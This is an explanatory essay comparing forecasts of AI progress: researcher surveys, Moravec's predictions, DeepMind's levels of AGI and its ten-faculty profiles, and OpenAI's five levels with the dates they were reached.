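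Moravec described what would count as evidence against his view. If greater computing power did not eventually produce human-level ability, he wrote, robots would still lack some skills even when their computers matched the whole brain, and scientists would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Hardware has now roughly matched the brain, and robots still lack many such skills. Because robots have kept improving, missing software and training data are a simpler explanation than an ability unique to brains. Either way, the multiples of 20 and 50 measured only the increases in computing power, and Moravec had no comparable measure of how hard the software would be to write.

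### How the surveys of AI researchers work

Grace's surveys draw on hundreds or thousands of people instead of one. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. Each of the survey's 32 milestones, from winning at poker to publishing new mathematics, went to a random subset of at least 24 people.

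The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. By then the list had grown to 39 tasks. Each person was asked about four, so each task received about 250 estimates. The team has also run a 2024 survey. Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), but they do not seem to have appeared.

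The questions ask when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but forecasts are hard to check without one, because the absence of a success may only mean that nobody with enough money has tried. The video game Angry Birds is a likely example. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to beat the best human players by 2019, and it still had not done so in 2023, but probably few large laboratories had made it a priority. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a related survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, avoided the problem by asking when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public.

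Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years. The others receive fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. The team then fits a smooth curve, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone being feasible by year t, the pooled forecast of N people is the average

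F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N,

and the published median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It is not the answer of the middle respondent, and it may be a year that nobody named.

### Ten milestones and what became of them

The table compares median forecasts from 2016 with the situation in December 2026. An occupation (truck driver, surgeon or AI researcher) counts as automated when machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. For AI researcher, the published 2016 figures are separate medians for people who had studied in Europe, Asia and North America.

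| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met around 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not clearly met: robots fold clothes, but people are generally faster |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | Met by about 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not met |
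| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met around 2022 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | Not met: driverless trucks work on some routes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Not met |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | Met in 2026, if people may choose some of the problems |
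| AI researcher | 2096, 2125 or 2140 | Not met, though AI does a growing share of the work |

The first check of these forecasts, Asterisk's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, was written soon after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". AI could write school essays but could not yet fold laundry or win at Angry Birds. On average, progress had been faster than the researchers expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics, so the errors partly cancelled out. Most of their forecasts for milestones decades away could not yet be shown to be wrong.

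The largest errors were among those distant milestones. In November 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human entrant had scored 90, 25 years ahead of the median forecast. The milestone for mathematical research was met within about a year of that, 33 years ahead of the median forecast. In 2023, respondents still thought AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input.

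The gaps between the survey's forecast dates imply how long each step would take. In the 2016 forecasts, the Putnam competition came 24 years after a good school essay, but the actual gap was about three years. Mathematical research was forecast to follow the Putnam by almost ten years and followed it by about one. The essay was expected four years after laundry folding but came first. Nobody in the survey forecast these intervals directly, because each question covered one milestone and different questions went to different people, but a planner who reads the list as a ladder will still infer them.

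Large language models wrote the essays, the Python code and the proofs, so the misses in those rows of the table reflect one large surprise and are not separate evidence that researchers are poor forecasters. The same could happen with any other list of AI milestones. If one advance can carry a system past several milestones at once, the intervals between their forecast dates are a poor guide to how much time people will have from one to the next.

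More recent forecasters have made a similar error over a much shorter period. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best AI would do on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The experts expected the rise from 14% to 33% to take about four years, but it seems to have taken a few months. Later scores may be lower because the benchmark's problems change.

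### Moravec's paradox and the order of the milestones

Moravec might have predicted the actual order of milestones better than the survey respondents did. His 1988 book *Mind Children* described what is now known as Moravec's paradox: it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) described a related gap in the 1950s, when electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks but the first reasoning and game-playing programs could match only individual beginners.

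Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have had to find food, escape predators and get around for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made their brains extremely good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic had no effect on survival, and people do it badly. He estimated that a person uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes on a calculation that a few hundred neurons wired for the purpose could finish in milliseconds. A task can therefore feel easy because the brain has a large, very old system for it, which is a reason to expect the task to be hard for a machine.

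In 2016, survey respondents expected AI to master laundry folding 28 years before the Putnam competition. In 2023, they still put folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets before the Putnam, and they put wiring a new house (17 years away) before writing a good machine-learning paper (19) or proving publishable theorems (22). They also placed the job of AI researcher later than that of surgeon. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. The respondents may have overrated the difficulty of the work they knew best.

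Moravec's own ladder also puts physical skill first and abstract reasoning last, though for a different reason. He put reasoning in the fourth generation because he was forecasting complete robots, and a robot needs a working model of the world before it can reason usefully about what is in front of it. He did not think reasoning was especially hard for machines. In *Mind Children* he expected the robots of half a century later to reason far better than people while moving and perceiving about as well as we do. The fourth generation would combine a third-generation machine with reasoning programs descended from theorem provers that already existed.

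Both forecasts were too early about physical chores, but only the survey respondents got the relative difficulty backwards. Moravec wrongly assumed that general abstract reasoning would require a capable body first. Language models instead learned from an enormous stock of human writing, and no comparable data existed for hand movements. His paradox explains why laundry is hard for robots, but not why computers became capable at mathematics when they did. In the 1990s, nearly every form of open-ended reasoning was also beyond computers.

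The paradox isn't a reliable rule for ordering milestones either. Surgery and truck driving combine movement with judgement and legal responsibility. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, while many desk jobs still need people. A forecaster in 2016 who moved every physical task to the end of the list would have done better on laundry and LEGO, but would still have had to guess when AI would master the Putnam competition.

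### What the wording of a question does to the dates

The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The surveys also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years, while others were given years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group's pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The two versions are logically equivalent, and the team doesn't know which is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

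Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap in the raw answers. When the question asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away. But when it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was only 30%, and it did not reach 50% until the question asked about 40 years.

A change of subject from tasks to jobs has an even larger effect. Some respondents were asked about tasks and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. They have been more than 60 years apart in every survey:

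| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2022 and 2023 results, say that they don't know why. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after others on specific jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Other answers conflict too. In 2023 the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, three years before the forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. That order is odd, even though different people answered the two questions and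 most human workers can't solve such problems.

The forecast date for machines mastering all tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less over that period. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Respondents in 2023 expected 15 of them later than respondents had in 2016, but expected machines to master all tasks sooner, so the forecast gap between those 15 tasks and mastery of all tasks had shrunk.

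### What a median leaves out

A defender of the surveys can reply that a median does not predict a specific year. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates, some of them long before. The pooled 2016 forecast included a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. Respondents also disagreed widely. The 50% date was 30 years away for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America.

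Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey shows how much the experts disagreed, which is hard to see from the medians alone. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of people's probabilities, where Grace and her colleagues had taken the mean. This moved the 50% date to 2073, while most reports had quoted the 2047 date for tasks. He has very little confidence that the median is the better way to combine the answers, but much more confidence that summaries should show the range of opinion. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that everything would be automated by 2048. He suggests reporting two points instead of a single year: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

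Opinions on full automation of labour were split as well as widely spread. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of people who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near one. A pooled median is unstable in such cases. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people are certain a milestone is five years away and the other 40 are certain it is 50 years away. The pooled median is five years, but if 20 people switch from five to 50, it jumps to 50. The jump gives no information about the dates in between, and a policy based on either median ignores a large minority.

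The spread in the forecasts is good evidence that the researchers did not rule out early success in mathematics, but it is a weaker defence of the order in which they placed the milestones. They could have been very unsure of every date and still have put laundry after the Putnam competition, but their median forecasts put laundry first in two surveys seven years apart.

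## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and human percentiles

The surveys asked when machines would do particular tasks better than people. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, published as *Position*), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, rates an AI system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The paper reviews nine competing definitions of AGI and proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

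| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa | None |
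| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A narrow system does a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To reach level 2, a general system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so the models were level 1 overall. A 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso",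 but rated no newer models.

Morris and colleagues say SAE's levels of driving automation made it possible to discuss policy and progress clearly, and they wanted the same for AGI. They classify AI on a matrix of performance and scope, and they give autonomy its own scale rather than merging everything into a single list. That scale has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people can choose lower ones. A driving examiner, for example, may still want a car with no automation after fully self-driving cars are common.

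In their autonomy scale, Morris and colleagues also forecast that fully autonomous agents, such as personal assistants that act on their own, would become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Companies have since sold agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, though nobody has shown that these agents are in the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks. It is debatable whether they count as fully autonomous, because the definition assumes an agent that acts as people would want and knows when to consult them.

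Morris and colleagues don't predict the order in which AI systems will acquire skills, but they warn that the order matters for safety. A system that mastered chemical engineering before it acquired sound ethical reasoning could be dangerous. They write that progress between levels "may be nonlinear", and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level sooner. They therefore don't assume equal steps, and they don't estimate the size of any step. They expect a risk to international stability if levels arrive faster than regulation or diplomacy can adapt.

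"Levels of AGI" does not supply a test for assigning its levels. It leaves open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share will probably be very high and less than 100%. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still give it different levels.

### The size of a percentile step

A percentile gives only a position in a ranking, even though it looks more precise than SAE's descriptions. To work out the difference in ability between two percentiles, we need to know how ability is spread among the people ranked.

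If ability follows a normal distribution, the 50th percentile is at the mean, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it and the 99th is 2.33 above it. The step from Competent to Expert therefore covers 1.28 standard deviations, and the step from Expert to Exceptional covers 1.04. The two steps are nearly the same size, although the first covers 40 percentile points and the second covers nine.

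Many kinds of output are distributed more unequally than in a bell curve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. If the natural logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the person at the 90th percentile produces 3.6 times as much as the median person, and the person at the 99th produces 10.2 times as much.

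| Unit | Competent to Expert | Expert to Exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile points | 40 | 9 |
| Standard deviations, if ability follows a bell curve | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Multiples of median output, if its logarithm does | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Depending on the unit, the second step is about a quarter the size of the first, four fifths its size, or two and a half times as large. None of these units measures how hard it is to build the machine.

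The step to level 5 also gets larger as more people take up the skill. On a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.8. The step up from the 99th percentile is therefore 0.9 standard deviations if 1,000 people have the skill and 2.5 if a million do.

Level 5 has no upper end. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, above the highest rating any human had achieved. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. Its expected score against the 2006 Rybka would be about 98% of the points, but both programs are at level 5.

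A system's rating can change by more than one level depending on whom it is compared with. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. Eric Martínez later estimated that it was at about the 48th percentile among people who had passed. If "skilled adults" means qualified lawyers, GPT-4 falls from Expert to just below Competent on that exam. Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with skilled adults. They rated DALL-E 2 Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general rather than illustrators.

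### How long machines took to cross the human range

If building a machine that matches a champion is only slightly harder than building one that matches a beginner, machines should move quickly from beginner to champion level. In 2020 AI Impacts, the group that ran the researcher surveys, collected the dates when machines reached these levels on several tasks.

Its chess history starts with a 1957 program that played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, and ends with Rybka. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956. It ends in 1994, when the program Chinook officially won the world title because its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six draws. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs had passed beginner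 level by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player 30 years later. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a strategy video game.

Progress was much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, on a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows.

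| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | 1957–2006 |
| Draughts | About 4 | About 38 | 1956–1994 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | Before 1987–2017 |
| StarCraft | – | About 20, to high professional level | – |
| Image recognition | Over 14 | 3, to the level of a trained person | 2012–2015 |

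In all three board games, programs spent longer inside the human range than they had spent reaching it. In image recognition they spent less time inside it, but the human scores are weak evidence. The untrained level is the median of five people, who were AI Impacts' own staff and some friends, and the trained level comes from one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody competes at this task as people do at chess, so a real champion might have scored much better, and machines might have taken longer to match that score.

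The apparent pace of progress in image recognition also depends on the unit. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Progress slowed from 6.5 to 3.6 percentage points a year, but it sped up from 0.13 to 0.18 nines a year when measured in the nines of reliability that Karpathy uses for self-driving cars. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) first said progress on this test was slowing, then added a correction after readers pointed out that the logarithm of the error rate had fallen roughly in a straight line.

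Chess has a better unit than percentiles, since an Elo gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and about 47 a year over the next 14. The early ratings are unreliable, and programs and people mostly play in separate pools, but there is no sign that progress changed markedly when programs passed the best human players.

Morris and colleagues give Deep Blue and AlphaGo as examples of level 4, so we can estimate how long the step to level 5 took in chess and Go. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Rybka reached level 5 nine years later. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by October 2017 a new version was clearly better than any human. The step therefore took nine years in chess and about a year and a half in Go. Both figures are minimums because earlier programs may already have deserved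 level 4.

Language models have crossed some ranges much faster than the game programs did. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Five years later, DeepSeek's model beat the best human score on the Putnam math exam. That is a wide range, because even many Putnam entrants score zero. AI Impacts mentions one year in which a third of entrants scored zero and another scored 100.

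A second, less clear case is ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple visual concepts. According to Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence*, people scored 91% in 2023 and language models scored about 60% in most categories. Research in 2025 put people's accuracy at 73% when they had to produce the answer grids themselves, and the best models above 77%. The models had improved, but they were still below the 2023 human score. About half of the change in the gap between models and people came from the lower human score.

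### The argument that the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, expected machines to cross the human range quickly. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. He then drew a second line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He reasoned that all human brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs much more.

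In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put this picture in terms of time. He imagined that AI would reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said, referring to one of the world's leading physicists.

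If Bostrom is right, a company could move quickly from a useful but limited system to an uncontrollable one. As the forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains, the width of the human range determines how much time people have between AI that affects the economy and AI that could threaten their existence. It therefore affects whether researchers can improve their safety methods gradually, over successive generations of systems.

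Five years before her group published its histories, Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will move quickly from the lowest human level to the highest. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some are very fast and others barely move. The slow ones have a broken part, such as a fuel tank, that might take an afternoon to fix. Someone building a first car from scratch can't conclude that it will soon go fast once it matches the slowest rocket car, because the broken car already contains nearly all the design work. Human brains may differ for the same reason. Harmful mutations keep appearing even as natural selection removes them, so people would vary in intelligence however hard it was to design a better brain. She adds that a dead person's brain is also very similar to a living one, yet AI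 passed the dead brain's level long ago and didn't quickly reach the living brain's level.

Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't evidence that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts acknowledges this, saying that variation among people is little evidence of how fast AI is likely to progress. The record in games is better evidence for a slow crossing.

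That record changed the mind of the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. His Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives several possible explanations for the conflict, one of which is that the human range really is enormous. He checks this roughly with the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against a factor of three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). He didn't know which comparison was right, and brain size is a poor measure of intelligence.

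In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, measured by the time AI takes to cover it. He also pointed out that this time was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024. Some defenders of his drawing say the crossing is slower than expected because language models learn from human writing. This takes them quickly to ordinary human ability, but much less of that writing comes from the very best minds.

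Even the fastest of these cases took longer than Bostrom's "few moments". But the cases are separate skills, and people improved the programs, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a general intelligence that might improve itself. The spread from three to 49 years makes it hard to believe in a fixed human range that takes a typical time to cross. The times differ partly because the pace of progress has varied greatly with the method. Progress in board games on 1960s hardware is a poor guide to language models in 2026, and the five years for contest mathematics may not predict how quickly later systems will improve.

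Alexander's other explanation is that a machine's abilities may never all be at the same human level. He thought self-driving cars were already better than people at reacting quickly and not getting lost, but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road. Their average fell within the human range, although few of their individual abilities did. If that is typical, systems appear to spend years "at human level" partly because their abilities are averaged.

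### Ten faculties instead of one level

DeepMind's newer framework reports the abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which three of the people behind the levels helped write, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

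Google DeepMind's newer framework proposes testing an AI system on many tasks for each of ten cognitive faculties, using questions it can't have seen in training. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms, and the ten scores together form its cognitive profile. The 2023 levels compared systems only with adults who had the relevant skill. Reaching the 90th percentile of the general public in reading a legal contract is much easier than reaching the 90th percentile of lawyers, so the new percentiles can't be converted into the old levels.

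Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They also considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

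Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, and if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11, or 9%. With that correlation, a system that just passes this test beats half of people on each faculty but only 9% of them on all ten at once. The phrase "matches the median human" could describe either result.

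A profile can also show which weaknesses limit a system. Suppose one system is at the 70th percentile on all ten faculties, while another is at the 99th on seven of them and around the 2nd on learning, memory and metacognition. Their averages are almost equal, but the first might be a useful general assistant, while the second would forget what it had learned and fail to notice its mistakes. A rule triggered by overall level would treat them alike, even if the second were far more dangerous in a field such as chemistry.

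In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale of general intelligence can be more than arbitrary. They argue that there are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so a system might rank above people under one reasonable formula and below them under another. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, so neither a high IQ score nor a silly mistake shows how capable it is overall. Their objection also applies, less severely, to the ten faculties, because someone must still choose and weight the tasks within each one. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and accept that AI may have abilities that don't fit it.

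DeepMind does not seem to have rated any current model on either scheme. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems, because good tests are missing for many of the ten faculties. To fill these gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Gubernaut* (2026) applies the ten faculties to working software, but only to describe what one added control layer contributes to an AI agent, and it states that this cannot produce a capability profile.

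The nearest thing to a rating of real models comes from outside DeepMind, in *A Definition of AGI* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It also uses ten domains, adapted from human psychological tests, and takes a well-educated adult as its standard. GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 still scored about zero on storing new long-term memories, which its overall score does not show.

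## OpenAI's five levels from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI ranks AI systems by the kind of work they can do, whereas DeepMind ranks them by the share of people they outperform. OpenAI's leaders presented five levels to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) made them public two days later. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with shorter definitions, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them.

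| Level | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Talks with people in ordinary language |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with innovations itself |
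| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same |

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. According to Bloomberg's report, they considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board to comment on it.

The two versions of a definition can describe abilities of very different difficulty. A robot vacuum cleaner takes actions, and a search engine can aid in invention, but working for days on someone's behalf or inventing something unaided is much harder. OpenAI does not seem to have published a test for any level. The levels also have no common unit. Level 2 is about how hard a problem is, level 3 about how long a system can work, level 4 about whether the result is new, and level 5 about the amount and variety of work. Axios suspected that the AI companies were only replacing one set of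 vague terms with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI.

### The dates of the levels

Without a test, the best available dates are those on which OpenAI or its leaders said that a system had reached a level.

| Level | First system | What it could do | Time since the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Hold a conversation | – |
| 2 | o1-preview, September 2024 | Work through a problem in mathematics, science or code before answering | 21 months |
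| 3 | Operator, January 2025 | Run errands in a web browser, such as ordering groceries | 4 months |
| 4 | None announced; the best candidate is an unreleased model, May 2026 | Disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry | 16 months |
| 5 | None announced | – | Over 6 months so far |

Even the announced dates are imprecise. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 18 September 2024 that o1 was taking the company to the beginning of level 2. Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024) records him saying about two weeks later that the company had "clearly got to level two", though the model on offer was still the same preview.

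Altman was similarly cautious about level 3 at first. In GoTranscript's transcript of the launch, *Introducing Operator* (2025), he calls Operator "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3". Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people score 72.4%. OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT six months later (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

Operator's errands took minutes, while the fuller description of level 3 involves several days of work. In October 2024 Altman spoke of agents that would think for "the equivalent of multiple days of human effort". *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan told the company's developer conference in September 2026 that its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Research is harder than most errands, so this is a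 severe test. But if level 3 requires an agent to manage such tasks most of the time, the step from level 2 had already taken two years and was not finished, instead of taking four months.

The date for level 4 depends on a mathematical result. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved the unit-distance problem of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about the answer, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and described the result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem.

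More results followed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers subjects from coding theory to lattice cryptography. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three larger discoveries:

- In mathematics, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction.
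- In computer science, they disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.
- In physics, they proved that the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers is mathematically well defined, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

Level 4 arrived well before May 2026 if AI that "can aid in invention" is enough, but someone who takes "innovators" to mean inventors of useful things could still say it has not arrived.

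### What Altman expected

People who present ladders rarely say how long the steps take, but Altman did. In September 2024 he said that moving from level 1 to level 2 "took a while" but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". In October he was a little less certain about the step from agents to systems that speed up scientific discovery, though he didn't expect it to take long. The 21, 4 and 16 months in the table are consistent with both remarks.

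On stage in October, Altman and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, also explained why the step from level 2 to level 3 would be short. They said a model that can reason can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them, so much of the work towards level 3 was already done at level 2. If that is right, the length of a step depends on how a developer reached the level below, and a company that reached level 2 differently might have taken much longer to build agents.

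The forecast's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI decides when to release a product and which level to assign to it. Altman doubted that the levels mark real breaks. He told the October audience that "the right framework is just this one exponential", but didn't say what quantity grows exponentially. He also said that most people would never agree on when AI had reached AGI. The one possible exception he gave was an AI system much better at AI research than all of OpenAI.

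Altman's later forecasts had dates. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had already arrived that year, and made two predictions (Altman, 2025). In October 2025, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added two goals for automated research, according to The Decoder.

| Date | Expectation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
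| June 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights, likely in 2026 | Met by May 2026 |
| June 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world, perhaps in 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2025 | An AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, according to Altman in September 2026 |
| October 2025 | A fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |

The prediction about novel insights was far better than the surveyed researchers' median date of 2059 for routinely proving important theorems. It was also much easier to make, since Altman was looking only a year ahead and knew what his laboratory was working on. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi called the forecasts bold but had reservations about the word "may" and the meaning of the other terms. The robot forecast is especially loose, because factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades.

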